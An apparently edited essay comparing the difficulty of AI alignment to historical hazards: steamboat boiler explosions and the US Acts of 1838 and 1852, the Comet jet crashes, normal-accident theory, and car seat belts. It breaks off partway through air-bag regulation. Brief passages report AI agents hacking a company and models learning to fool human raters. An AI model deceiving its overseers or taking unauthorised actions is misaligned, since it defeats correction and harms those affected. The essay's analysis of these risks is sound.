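# Past hazards with known technical fixes whose outcomes depended on institutions, and what they suggest about AI

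## How hard AI alignment may be, and why people turn to past hazards

Steam boilers, cars and aircraft went on killing people long after engineers knew how to prevent most of the deaths, and nuclear reactors have failed disastrously in ways that specialists had warned about. In such cases there was a technical fix, meaning a device, design or procedure that prevents most of a given harm at a bearable cost. The outcome then depended on whether anyone required the fix, installed it, checked it and penalised those who left it out. People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have started looking at this history because making advanced AI safe might be a similar problem, one that developers can solve, but only if they take the trouble.

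The technical part of that problem is called alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), written for newspaper readers, defines it more loosely as making AI behave in line with human values and intent. The difficulty starts with how companies build these systems. Developers train a modern model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, and somebody or something has to do the scoring. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a statement by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compares the problem to chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice can't spot a grandmaster's. If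 a system is much more competent than the people judging it, their approval is weak evidence that it is doing what they want.

People disagree about how far off that situation is. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025) that he thought most large language models of the day were pretty well aligned. He still worried, because these were models whose work people could read through and check for problems. The failures researchers had found were mostly easy to catch, since the models spelled out their reasoning in plain text. Fixing those failures is weak evidence about failures nobody can see. Even visible failures have since had consequences. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, hacked another technology company, Hugging Face, and WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated,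 what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) links the incident to a run of new bills in Congress.

### Estimates of the difficulty

Anthropic's 2023 statement describes three scenarios for how hard alignment may be. In the optimistic one, existing training techniques are largely enough, and the main dangers are misuse, job losses from automation and shifts in international power. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a plausible result of advanced AI, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, people cannot control a system broadly more capable than themselves, so they must not build it.

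Anthropic did not commit to an optimistic, intermediate or pessimistic scenario, and described a different job for itself in each. In the intermediate scenario, its job is to identify safe methods of training powerful systems and to spread those methods. It also warned that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist.

A few months later Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew the same spectrum as a graph with five markers: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. The steam engine stands for a long practical engineering job, done bit by bit and with plenty of accidents. Apollo, the American programme that landed astronauts on the Moon from 1969 to 1972, was enormous and expensive, but within reach of a government that had decided to pay for it. P versus NP is the open mathematical question of whether a computer that can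 quickly check a proposed answer to a problem can always find an answer quickly too. Completing a very large sudoku, for example, seems to be much harder than checking a completed one, but nobody has proved that it has to be. Mathematicians have worked on the question since 1971, and it isn't obvious that more money or staff would settle it, because they lack an idea for how to solve it.

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a 2026 forum essay, tries to estimate the size of these markers in person-years (one person working full time for one year). Most of the figures come from asking AI models for order-of-magnitude estimates, so they are loose. The estimate for safety work on steam engines is 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries. For rocketry, from the first theory to the end of Apollo, it is 3.3 to 3.7 million, though that covers all of the engineering and not only the safety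 work. P versus NP has taken perhaps 3,000 to 6,000 so far, far less than Apollo, which shows that the right-hand side of Olah's graph measures something other than the amount of work.

If the breakdown of the steam figure is even roughly right, most of the labour that made steam safe went into inspecting boilers. Inspectors account for 10,000 to 20,000 person-years, compared with 2,000 to 8,000 for materials testing, valve engineering and writing codes, and 100 to 300 for early inventors' work on safety valves and pressure control.

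On the same count, alignment has had somewhere between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years of work. Steam safety had reached the low end of that range by about 1870, when the outline of a solution was in view, and the high end around 1900, when the job was more or less done. Few people in the field would say that alignment is more or less done, so the essay ranks it as harder than steam safety. It ranks alignment as probably easier than Apollo, though it describes this as a gut judgement, and offers a guess that the work is 10 to 20 percent complete. These comparisons assume that a person-year produces similar progress in different fields, and there is no strong reason to believe that.

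Hubinger uses the graph differently, asking what kind of failure developers will have to fix. If they only need to train away faults they can easily detect, the problem is at the trivial or steam-engine end, and he expects them to solve it. Dickens disputes that they would in *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*. Hubinger thinks the evidence so far does little to rule out a problem as hard as Apollo, but he is more sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP.

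*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (Martin, 2023) gives the most detailed version of the spectrum, expanding Olah's graph into a scale. Each level corresponds to the least demanding technique that would align an AI system powerful enough to transform society.

| Level | What would be enough | What that involves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training | Models pick up the common-sense meaning of their instructions |
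| 2 | Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate outputs across many situations, and training favours what they rate highly |
| 3 | Constitutional AI | Feedback from AI models supplements the human ratings and covers rare cases |
| 4 | Scalable oversight | AI tools help people supervise work they could not judge unaided |
| 5 | Scalable oversight with AI research assistance | Models that are already aligned help to invent better supervision |
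| 6 | Oversight with interpretability | Supervisors also examine a model's internal processes for signs of deception |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous systems | Models defeat oversight, but researchers can still contain and study them |
| 8 | Theory developed in advance | Abilities jump too suddenly for experiments to be safe or useful |
| 9 | A new paradigm | Developers abandon deep learning, the method behind today's leading models |
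| 10 | Nothing | Alignment is impossible in principle |

The important difference is between levels 3 and 4. Up to level 3, rewarding good behaviour produces a system that can be trusted. From level 4 on, a model that its human judges rate perfectly may have learned to predict what they will approve of rather than learned the goal they had in mind. In July 2023, Martin placed the techniques that companies applied to their best models between levels 2 and 3, with much research under way on levels 4 to 6.

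In the comments on the post, John Wentworth objected that the ladder's bottom rungs are in the wrong order. He argued that giving a model good instructions would be safer than using human feedback, because feedback selects for outputs that fool the person giving it, so more of it may mean more deception. Martin replied that if alignment is easy, these flaws stay small enough for careful raters to handle. Joseph Bloom objected that much of the ladder rests on conjecture about systems nobody has observed. Martin largely conceded this and said he had meant the ladder as an unscientific way for people in governance to orient themselves. That description seems about right. None of these scales provides a probability, but people can use them to state how hard their arguments assume alignment to be.

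### The middle-difficulty scenario

The comparison with past hazards is about the middle-difficulty scenario, in which aligning advanced AI is achievable but takes substantial deliberate work that a careless or hurried developer could skip. This corresponds to Anthropic's intermediate scenario, to the stretch of Olah's graph from the steam engine to Apollo, and to about levels 2 to 7 on Martin's ladder. Level 2 belongs in this range, though it may look too easy, because Martin claims that human feedback works at that level if developers apply it diligently, and companies in a hurry tend to be less diligent.

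At the two ends of the spectrum, institutions have less to do with alignment itself. If alignment takes no extra effort, nobody has a safety method to neglect, though misuse is still a problem, and arguably a relatively bigger one. If alignment is impossible, there is no method to require, and institutions can only stop people from building the systems. In the middle, a method exists or is within reach, but it takes time and money, and it protects people only where it is used. Every developer that matters has to use it, which mostly means the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time.

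Even if each developer is likely to apply the method properly, there can be a substantial chance that at least one doesn't. Suppose there are five frontier developers, and each has a 90 percent chance of applying the method properly, independently of the others. The chance that all five do so is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 percent. To get the chance of at least one lapse down to around 5 percent, each company would have to be 99 percent reliable. The example assumes that a single careless developer is enough to cause the disaster, which might be too pessimistic. It also leaves out competition, which makes lapses more likely, since a company that sees a rival skipping the work has a reason to skip it too.

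Martin draws a similar conclusion from his ladder. On the easy levels, he worries mainly about misuse, unusually reckless developers and institutional mistakes that lead to failure on technically easy problems. On the intermediate levels, he wants governments to ensure that the leading projects have enough time to implement the solutions. He notes that a technique too weak for the problem will still make a system look aligned in the short term, so a developer could cut corners without others noticing, and possibly without realizing it themselves.

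Anthropic's conduct in late 2026 fairly illustrates middle-difficulty thinking. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Ortutay reports that he said no particular incident had prompted the delay, that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that the industry has to slow down enough to do it. If he is right, the fix requires delays like this one. But Anthropic chose to delay, and its choice doesn't bind its competitors. Amodei's essay also called for mandatory testing and for a power to block models whose safety has not kept pace with their capabilities.

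Proposals of this kind rely on a small vocabulary that older industries have used for a long time.

- A regulator is a public body with legal power to make rules for an industry and to check that firms follow them.
- A safety standard is a written statement of what a product or procedure must do, or contain, to count as safe enough.
- Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm that one has caused.
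- Enforcement is whatever makes it costly to break the rules, such as inspections, fines, orders to stop and prosecutions.

The Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, contains most of these. According to WLRN, it would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could license independent organisations to assess AI companies. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk", and companies that disobeyed would risk civil or criminal penalties.

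Liability is poorly suited to the worst cases. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams, argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds can pay the victims of a chemical plant explosion, but that these tools all assume someone can pay for the harm afterwards. That assumption fails for a catastrophe on the scale that some AI developers themselves describe. The piece concludes that only rules that apply beforehand will work: licensing, independent testing and the authority to halt the activity.

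### Older industries in the AI politics of 2026

Comparisons like the chemical plant are now common in political argument about AI. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* likened AI to cars, airplanes and drugs and proposed a regulator modeled on the US Federal Aviation Administration. On 2 December, Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that the health department would shut down a restaurant that made its customers sick, but Congress was letting companies release AI without even basic safeguards (Common Dreams, *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*, 2026). President Trump has appealed to history for the opposite purpose. When several AI executives called for a slowdown in September, he asked when the leaders of any industry had ever sought regulation that could bankrupt them.

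The Los Angeles Times commentary *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) has the longest list of precedents. It expresses distrust of rules the AI industry designs for itself and argues that regulation almost always arrives well after the damage. A court in effect outlawed hydraulic mining in California in 1884, when the Sacramento Valley was already wrecked. Congress set up the Securities and Exchange Commission five years after the stock market crash of 1929. Doctors had identified black lung, the disease that coal dust causes in miners, by the mid-nineteenth century, but federal oversight of the dust began only in 1969.

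These examples show less than the people using them would like. A health department can close a restaurant because there are accepted ways to tell that food is unsafe, but nobody yet has an equivalent test for a model more capable than its examiners. The newspaper's list shows that regulation came late, which may have happened because nobody knew what to do about the harm, or because people knew and didn't do it. Only a failure to use a known fix tells us much about the middle-difficulty scenario. The first question is therefore how well institutions put fixes for serious hazards into use once those fixes existed, and what made some institutions so much faster than others. The second is whether that record applies to AI at all.

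## When a hazard counts as solvable, and its outcome as decided by institutions

Saying that people failed to use a known fix implies that the fix was available and that better institutions would have led people to use it. Both claims are easy to make in hindsight, so they need definitions strict enough to exclude some cases.

A hazard was technically solvable at a given date if, on that date, all of the following held:

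- A fix existed as a working device or procedure.
- Someone had shown that it worked.
- The people who would have had to pay for it could afford it.
- A competent person could have recognised it as a fix without hindsight.

The hardest condition to judge is whether officials at the time could have recognized the fix. Inventors tend to offer dozens of remedies for a hazard, most of them useless. An official had to choose among all of them without knowing, as a historian does, which ones would survive.

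An outcome was decided by institutions if, with the same fix available, the harm would have been a good deal smaller under different rules or enforcement that the country could realistically have adopted. Nobody can observe the same place at the same time under both sets of rules, so the evidence has to come from comparing periods or countries, which usually differ in other ways too.

A hazard can meet one definition without meeting the other. A cheap fix that saves its owner money may spread without any rule, and a ban can reduce the harm from a hazard that nobody knows how to fix. The cases that matter for middle-difficulty alignment meet both definitions. Boilers on American steamboats are a standard example, though they fit the definitions less well than people usually assume.

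### How a boiler bursts

A steam boiler is a closed metal vessel partly filled with water and heated by a fire underneath. It often has flues, which are tubes that carry hot gas through the water. In a cylindrical boiler of radius r and wall thickness t, steam at pressure p stretches the metal with a stress of pr/t. A typical boiler on the western rivers (the Mississippi and its tributaries) was 42 inches across, with iron plates a quarter of an inch thick. At a steam pressure of 110 pounds per square inch, the stress in the plates was 110 × 21 ÷ 0.25, or 9,240 pounds per square inch.

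Good wrought iron broke at very roughly 50,000, so the nominal margin was about fivefold. The actual margin was smaller because rivet holes weakened the seams, corrosion to half the original thickness doubled the stress, and red-hot iron lost most of its strength. Once the shell opened, the pressure dropped and water far above its normal boiling point turned to steam almost at once. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) retells a captain's account of the steamboat *Knoxville*, which exploded at New Orleans in December 1850. One of its boilers flew through the cabin of a neighbouring steamer and landed in the ladies' cabin of another.

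A safety valve is a weighted lid that steam lifts at a set pressure. It works as long as nobody adds weight to it. Steamboat engineers often did, because a boat that lost power in a strong current could hit the rocks and its passengers could drown. Reformers therefore wanted a second valve in a locked case.

Low water was a separate danger. If the level fell below the tops of the flues, the fire heated the exposed metal until it failed. On western steamboats the water typically stood only about an inch above the flues, compared with about 14 inches in a locomotive. The main engine drove the pump that fed the boiler, so the pump stopped whenever the boat did, while the fire kept burning. Explosions therefore happened mostly at or near landings. A water gauge showed the engineer the level, and a pump with its own power supply, which rivermen called a "doctor", kept the boiler filled.

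Inspectors use the hydrostatic test to find weakness in a boiler before there is any steam in it. They fill the boiler with cold water and pump it to well above the working pressure. Cold water stores little energy, so a bad boiler leaks or tears instead of exploding. The Senate Committee on Commerce, reporting in March 1840, considered this the only practicable way to test a boiler's strength. Plates that looked equally good could differ sevenfold or eightfold in the strain they would bear, so an inspector could learn very little by looking at them.

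### When the fix became available

Most of these measures were old by 1840. A British parliamentary committee had recommended sounder metal, pressure tests and paired safety valves in 1817. France required similar measures, along with plugs of an alloy that melted if the boiler overheated. The Senate committee reported that accidents were very rare in France, but it did not say how many boats the French had, which weakens this evidence.

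The fix was affordable for the trade as a whole, but an owner who paid for it was at a disadvantage against one who didn't. The committee said that its proposed rules would not be very expensive for owners. Bernhardt puts the price of safety devices at between tens of dollars and 150 dollars or more, which was small next to the 100,000 dollars that one new lake steamer had cost, although the typical river boat was more modest. He also found that owners, builders and crews were chronically short of cash, and that many owners thought wrought iron was too expensive when cast iron would do.

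Recognising the fix was harder, because nobody agreed on why boilers exploded. Some engineers thought that water inside the boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, which then ignited. Others blamed electricity. In 1830 the Treasury agreed to pay for experiments, expected to cost about 1,500 dollars, at the Franklin Institute, a society for the mechanical arts in Philadelphia. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* describes the equipment, which included an iron boiler set in a brick furnace and a small boiler with glass walls that let the experimenters watch the water. The experimenters also burst boilers on purpose in a quarry outside the city.

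The work disproved several theories. No hydrogen formed, and a slow rise in pressure could burst a boiler as violently as a sudden one. Adding water to overheated steam lowered the pressure, though many people had thought it produced a surge. The French alloy was flawed because the steam squeezed out some of its ingredients, which changed its melting point. The Institute reported in 1836 and 1837 and recommended inspection, minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalties.

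Few people on the rivers read any of this, and the separate printing ran to only 500 copies (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi 1994, *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*). Four years after the Institute reported, the Senate committee still blamed explosions partly on foaming water that flashed into steam when it met overheated vapour, a theory close to the one the experiments had refuted. Yet it asked for the right remedies: a twice-yearly pressure test, better gauges, a locked safety valve and hand pumps. Boiler insurers later reached a much simpler view. According to the engineering handbook *Steam*, their experience showed that boilers exploded because they were too weak for the pressure inside them. A pressure test detects that weakness whatever the inspector believes about its cause.

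Other devices fooled well-placed people. Cadwallader Evans, a Pittsburgh inventor, developed a "safety guard" that used a melting alloy to warn the engineer of danger. It grew out of the Institute's research, and the captain who had watched the *Knoxville* explode wanted Congress to make it compulsory. The Treasury had it installed on hundreds of boats by 1855. Bernhardt concludes that it apparently did not work well. Working engineers called it a humbug, and their resistance ended its use by the early 1860s. Inventors had submitted more than 400 designs for such guards to the patent office by 1848, yet an official with good scientific advice still backed a poor one.

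Boiler explosions probably count as solvable from 1836, at least as far as strong plates, a pressure test and a locked valve are concerned. A sceptic could argue for about 1850, when glass gauges that stayed clear became practical and the Commissioner of Patents had just circulated 10,000 copies of the Institute's findings. The choice matters because explosions on the western rivers killed nearly 2,000 people from 1837 to 1852, and hardly any of those deaths count as a failure to use a known fix if the later date is used.

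### The Acts of 1838 and 1852

*Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a law student's history of the legislation, lists the obstacles to regulation as opposition from owners, disagreement about causes, and doubt about whether Congress had the constitutional power to interfere. The explosion of the *Moselle* near Cincinnati in April 1838, which killed well over a hundred people, overcame these obstacles.

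Congress passed its *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* in July. Owners had to have their boilers inspected every six months by someone the local federal judge had appointed, who charged them five dollars for an opinion on whether the boiler was sound. The Act set no standard of soundness and required no test. It relied more on punishment after an accident. A crew member whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labour, and in a civil suit the court would presume that negligence had caused an explosion unless the owner could show otherwise.

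The Act worked badly. The Senate committee found that some inspectors had taken the master's word and signed certificates without going aboard, and that the law provided no penalty for this. Inspectors rarely if ever made pressure tests, because the Act did not require them. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing.

The Act of August 1852 changed inspectors' duties. They had to test every passenger steamer's boilers with water at one and a half times the working pressure, before first use and once a year afterwards. The working limit for a new high-pressure boiler of the standard size and best construction was 110 pounds per square inch. Each boat needed working water and steam gauges and a supply of feed water whether or not it was moving. The inspector could put one safety valve beyond the crew's reach. A boat could not get a licence to carry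 passengers without proof that it met these requirements. The Act also provided for the licensing of engineers, moved the cost of inspection from the owners to the government, and dropped the presumption of negligence.

These are the explosions and deaths on the western rivers before and after each Act, calculated from the rates and mileages that Langlois and colleagues report. A person-mile is one passenger or crew member carried one mile.

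| Years | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1834–38 | 53 | 634 | 23 | 273 |
| 1839–43 | 39 | 316 | 10 | 81 |
| 1844–47 | 43 | 342 | 10 | 76 |
| 1848–52 | 69 | 899 | 8 | 106 |
| 1853–57 | 29 | 232 | 2 | 19 |
| 1858–60 | 18 | 346 | 2 | 42 |

Langlois and colleagues found no measurable effect of the weak 1838 Act after allowing for crowding, the age of the fleet and a trend toward safer travel that began in the 1820s. The death rate did fall by 70 percent after 1838, but that year was unusually bad and travel was already getting safer. They did find an effect for the 1852 Act, which they estimated went with about 65 percent fewer explosions per person-mile than the trend would predict.

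They also projected the earlier pattern forward to estimate what would have happened without the 1852 Act. Their projected rates imply about 130 explosions from 1853 to 1860, compared with the actual 47. At the average death toll of those years, the difference is roughly a thousand lives. The projected rate fell from more than four times the actual rate in 1853 to less than twice in 1860. If the projection is right, the Act saved lives by bringing forward a level of safety that the trade was already approaching.

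Langlois and colleagues, who take the sceptical side in this debate, point out that steamboats were never out of control in the way reformers claimed, and that the death rate from explosions was of the same order as that of car travel for much of the twentieth century. They suggest that federal research on boilers may have done more for safety than federal rules. A research programme paid for by the Treasury is also an institution, so this doesn't really support the view that institutions were unimportant, but it is a fair objection to giving inspectors all the credit.

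A more awkward problem is that the fix itself was changing. Independent pumps, clear glass gauges and wrought-iron boiler ends all spread in the few years before 1852. To check for this, Langlois and colleagues looked for a similar break in 1848 and in 1850 and found none, which suggests that the Act was the cause. Enforcement was also patchy. Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors* complained that officials in New York were not holding owners to the new requirements. On the western rivers, according to Bernhardt, engineers usually ran at 175 to 200 pounds per square inch, and inspectors were content if they could hold them to 170, which was still above the 165 pounds at which the law required them to test a standard boiler. It is therefore hard to be sure that the test itself saved the lives, as Langlois and colleagues suspect it did. The licensing of engineers, the pumps and the inspectors'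 power to refuse a certificate may have contributed as much.

Contemporary claims about the Act's effect are unreliable. A campaigner for the Act wrote in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* that no passenger had died on the Mississippi system in the first seven months of 1853, compared with more than 500 people in the same months of 1852. Deaths did fall, but explosions on those rivers killed about 238 people in all of 1852, so he was either counting every kind of accident or exaggerating. In 1860 Scientific American reported that explosions had killed far fewer people that year than in any year since the law took effect, but the figures for the mid-1850s contradict this. Deaths rose after 1857 because explosions killed about 19 people each instead of 8, not because they became more frequent.

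On balance, the boilers meet both definitions, with qualifications. The weak Act and the strong Act, passed 14 years apart, applied to much the same machines, but only the strong one had a statistically detectable effect. Inspection before voyages, rather than liability after explosions, seems to have made explosions rarer, since the decline came just when Congress made it harder for victims to win in court.

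### Boilers on land, and a fix that grew with its inspectors

The steamboat Acts did not cover factories, where the early push for boiler safety came from an insurer, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866. A year earlier, the steamboat *Sultana*, badly overloaded and with a poorly patched boiler, had exploded near Memphis and killed well over a thousand people, despite the 1852 Act. Hartford's own engineers inspected the boilers it insured, and the company paid if one burst, so it had a financial reason to inspect them well. This addressed a problem the Senate committee had noted in 1840, that ordinary insurance reduced the owner's risk without reducing the public's.

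But Hartford could inspect only the boilers of owners who bought its policies, and it could not set a standard for everyone else. Manufacturers began asking for one. Meier's *Revision of Boiler Laws of United States Steamboat Inspection Service* describes how a committee of boiler makers met the federal steamboat inspectors in January 1903 with a plan to rewrite the boiler law around a uniform specification. Two years later a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and more than 50 people died as the building collapsed and burned. Massachusetts soon wrote its own boiler rules. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) then drew up a model code for other states to adopt, completing it in 1914 and publishing it in 1915. Meier, as the society's president, had appointed the committee that wrote it.

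Part of the fix existed before the institutions did, and part came out of their work. Pressure tests and paired valves were available decades before anyone enforced them, but much of the rest came later. Inventors took out almost no patents for steam gauges before the Act of 1852 required gauges, and about 30 afterwards in the 1850s. The Treasury's inspectors tried the Evans guard on working boats, and within a decade engineers had forced it out of use. Insurers' records settled the argument about what caused explosions. The ASME code specified materials and construction in more detail than anyone could have supplied in 1836. The forum essay's estimate that inspection took most of the labour of steam safety suggests the same pattern, if its rough figures are right. A regulator that waited for the finished fix would have waited until 1915 and would have lacked much of the experience that produced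 it.

### The Comet, where the knowledge was missing

The de Havilland Comet, a British aircraft that entered service in 1952 as the first jet airliner, is a useful contrast. Two Comets broke up in the air in 1954, one near the island of Elba in January and the other near Naples in April. The cause was metal fatigue, in which repeated loading makes small cracks grow until a part fails under a load it has carried many times before. Each flight pressurised and depressurised the cabin, and the metal skin cracked where stress concentrated around its openings.

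Engineers knew about metal fatigue, but they misjudged how high the stress rose at those openings and how few flights it would take to cause a failure. De Havilland had tested for fatigue by repeatedly pressurising a section of cabin, which failed after about 18,000 cycles. But the company had already used the same section to prove the cabin's strength, at around twice the working pressure. That first loading stretched the metal slightly at its most stressed points, which made it more resistant to fatigue than the metal in the Comets that carried passengers. After the Naples crash, government engineers at Farnborough put a whole Comet in a water tank and cycled the pressure in its cabin. The cabin failed after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights.

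On the definitions above, the hazard was not technically solvable in 1952. Thicker skin and better-shaped openings would have helped, but nobody could tell that the aircraft needed them. A stricter inspector applying the rules of the day would still have passed the Comet, because de Havilland had done more than those rules required, so no plausible change in enforcement would have prevented the Elba crash.

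The Naples crash is harder to classify. The airline had grounded its Comets after the Elba crash. Investigators had not found the cause, but engineers made dozens of changes to address the causes they could think of, and the aircraft went back into service in March. About two weeks later, the Naples crash killed 21 people. A rule that kept the aircraft grounded until investigators explained the first crash would have saved them, even without a fix. The Comet was mainly a technical failure, but officials can still decide how many people a hazard reaches before they understand it.

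### Whether good organisation is ever enough

The Comet had a single flaw that research could find. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984), with the Three Mile Island nuclear accident as his main example, that some technologies will have accidents however well people run them. If he is right, better rules and enforcement cannot eliminate the harm from those technologies.

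Perrow's argument depends on two properties of a system. It is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see at the time. It is tightly coupled if one step follows another quickly, with little slack and no easy way to pause. In a system with both properties, several small failures, each harmless alone, can combine into an accident that nobody recognises in time to stop it. He called such accidents normal because they follow from how the system is built, not because they are frequent, and he thought most accidents have simpler causes.

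The part of the argument most relevant to institutions is about who should be in charge. Complex systems need decentralised authority, because only the people close to the trouble can work out what is happening, but tightly coupled systems leave no time to improvise, so they need central authority and drilled responses. An organisation can't fully do both. Adding safety devices may not help either, since each device is another part that can interact with the rest.

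Steamboats had a small example of this. The Act of 1838 ordered crews to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped, to keep the pressure down. The Senate committee pointed out that with the feed pump also stopped, opening the valve drained the water faster and exposed the flues, the danger Congress wanted to avoid. But a boiler has few enough parts that someone could work this out within two years, and in 1852 Congress dealt with it by requiring a water supply at all times. Boilers are tightly coupled but not very complex, so their history can't refute Perrow.

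Organisations that run complex, fast-moving systems with very few accidents are a better test. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, a political scientist at Berkeley, and his colleagues began studying American air traffic control, the flight decks of Navy aircraft carriers, and a power company that ran a nuclear plant. They called these high-reliability organisations. On a carrier, they found that officers ran routine work through the ordinary chain of command, but when the pace rose, decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem. Even a junior sailor who saw a danger could stop a landing. Crews trained constantly, reported their own mistakes and kept spare people and equipment on hand.

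Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist, suggested how this avoids Perrow's dilemma. An organisation can centralise its assumptions and habits through training and shared stories, and leave decisions to people on the spot, who will tend to act as its leaders would have wanted. Later, he and his colleagues described such organisations as preoccupied with failure. They treat a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, as a sign that something is wrong, whereas other organisations would take it as proof that their defences work.

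There are good reasons to doubt the high-reliability view. La Porte's group chose organisations because they had done well, so its research can show that high reliability is possible but not how often organisations that try for it succeed. The Navy also had money, discipline and constant practice at the same manoeuvres, which most organisations lack. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the record of American nuclear weapons, an area where the high-reliability view ought to do well. He found a long series of near misses, some of them caused by safety measures, and concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow.

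It's hard to say what evidence would count against Perrow's theory. If a complex system runs for decades without a disaster, a defender can always reply that the disaster hasn't happened yet.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to about whether institutions matter. An outcome counts as decided by institutions if rules change the amount of harm, even if they don't eliminate it. Perrow classified airliners as complex and tightly coupled, yet flying has become far safer since he wrote. His argument rules out relying on good management where even one accident would be unacceptable. Perrow himself was willing to keep and improve airliners and chemical plants, but he wanted to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

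## From available to used: crash protection in cars

The steamboat Act of 1852 applied to vessels that each needed an inspector's certificate before they could carry passengers. Cars are harder to regulate. There are hundreds of millions of them, they stay on the road for a decade or more, and the most valuable safety device in them does nothing until somebody buckles it. That makes them a good place to study adoption lag, the time between the demonstration of a technical fix and its use by nearly everyone exposed to the hazard. The lag has four stages:

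- Demonstration to rule: someone has shown that a device works, but nobody has to fit it.
- Rule to new cars: a requirement exists, but its deadline hasn't arrived.
- New cars to the whole fleet: every new car has the device, but most people still drive older ones.
- Installed to actually used: the device is in the car, but the people in the car ignore it or turn it off.

These are rough dates for three devices in the United States. Automatic emergency braking uses cameras or radar to detect an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver hasn't.

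| | Three-point belt | Frontal air bag | Automatic emergency braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| First on sale | 1959 (Sweden) | 1970s | 2000s |
| Federal requirement | 1967 | 1984 as one option, 1991 by statute | 2024 |
| Deadline for all new cars | 1968 | 1997 | 2029, perhaps 2031 |
| Use | 14 percent in 1984, 90 percent in 2016 | Automatic | Automatic |

The stages can overlap, and manufacturers sometimes fit a device long before they are required to. For seat belts, the longest delay was in the last stage, after belts were installed in cars but before they were widely used.

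### Why a longer stop is a gentler one

A body moving at speed v that stops over a distance d has an average deceleration of v²/2d. Suppose a car hits a wall at 30 miles per hour (13.4 metres per second) and its front end crushes by 60 centimetres. The cabin slows at about 150 metres per second squared, or 15 times the acceleration of gravity, which a belted adult will usually survive. An unbelted driver keeps moving while the car stops around him, then hits the steering wheel or windscreen and stops in perhaps 5 centimetres instead of 60, at twelve times the deceleration.

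A crumple zone is a section of the car's body designed to collapse in a crash, giving the cabin more distance to stop in. A seat belt holds the occupant to the cabin early enough that they slow down over that distance too. It also puts the load on the pelvis and ribcage, which can bear it, and keeps people from being thrown from the car. An air bag spreads the remaining load over the head and chest. It works best with a belt, since an unbelted person may be out of position when it inflates, and a frontal air bag does little in a rollover.

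### Volvo's belt and the 1966 Act

Volvo began fitting the three-point belt in 1959. Its designer, Nils Bohlin, had worked on aircraft ejection seats, and his belt ran a single strap across the lap and chest that the wearer could fasten with one hand. Volvo let other manufacturers use the patent for free. In 1967 Bohlin presented an analysis of some 28,000 Swedish crashes in which no belted occupant had died at speeds below 60 miles per hour, while unbelted people had died at speeds as low as 12. The delay before widespread use can therefore be measured from 1959, when a working belt was available, or from 1967, when there were statistics on its effectiveness.

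Simple lap belts came earlier. American cars first had them factory-installed in 1956, according to *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015), a review for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, the federal car-safety regulator). They were optional, and few people wore them.

Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, turned this into a political issue with *Unsafe at Any Speed* in November 1965. He argued that manufacturers could have protected people from the "second collision", in which the occupant hits the inside of the car, but had spent the money on styling instead. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologise at a Senate hearing in March 1966. In September 1966 Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which required a new federal agency, soon to become NHTSA, to write safety standards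 for all new cars.

The agency wrote the first standards quickly. It proposed a standard for door locks in December 1966, adopted it in February 1967 and put it into effect on 1 January 1968. From that date it also required lap belts in new cars, with shoulder belts for the outer front seats. (Most cars had separate lap and shoulder straps until the 1974 models.)

The agency moved quickly partly because it borrowed from standards the industry had already written. In the 1950s researchers had found that car doors often burst open in crashes, letting people be thrown out. According to Kahane, in one research sample a door opened in 43 percent of crashes for cars built before 1956, 17 percent for 1964–66 models and 12 percent for 1967–68 models. Most of the improvement came before any federal rule, though the last of it came while Congress was already holding hearings. But stronger door locks,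 unlike seat belts, worked without the owner's cooperation.

### The interlock and the long fight over air bags

Kahane reports that about 99 percent of adults in rear seats did not wear a belt in the 1970s. Drivers wore belts only slightly more often. NHTSA tried making belts hard to ignore and requiring passive restraints, such as air bags, which protect people who do nothing.

Under a 1972 rule, cars built from August 1973 had to have either passive restraints or an ignition interlock, which stopped the engine from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Almost every manufacturer chose the interlock. It roughly doubled belt use in the cars that had it, but owners hated it, partly because a heavy bag of groceries on the passenger seat could keep the car from starting. In October 1974 Congress prohibited NHTSA from requiring interlocks and banned any warning buzzer that sounded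 for more than eight seconds.

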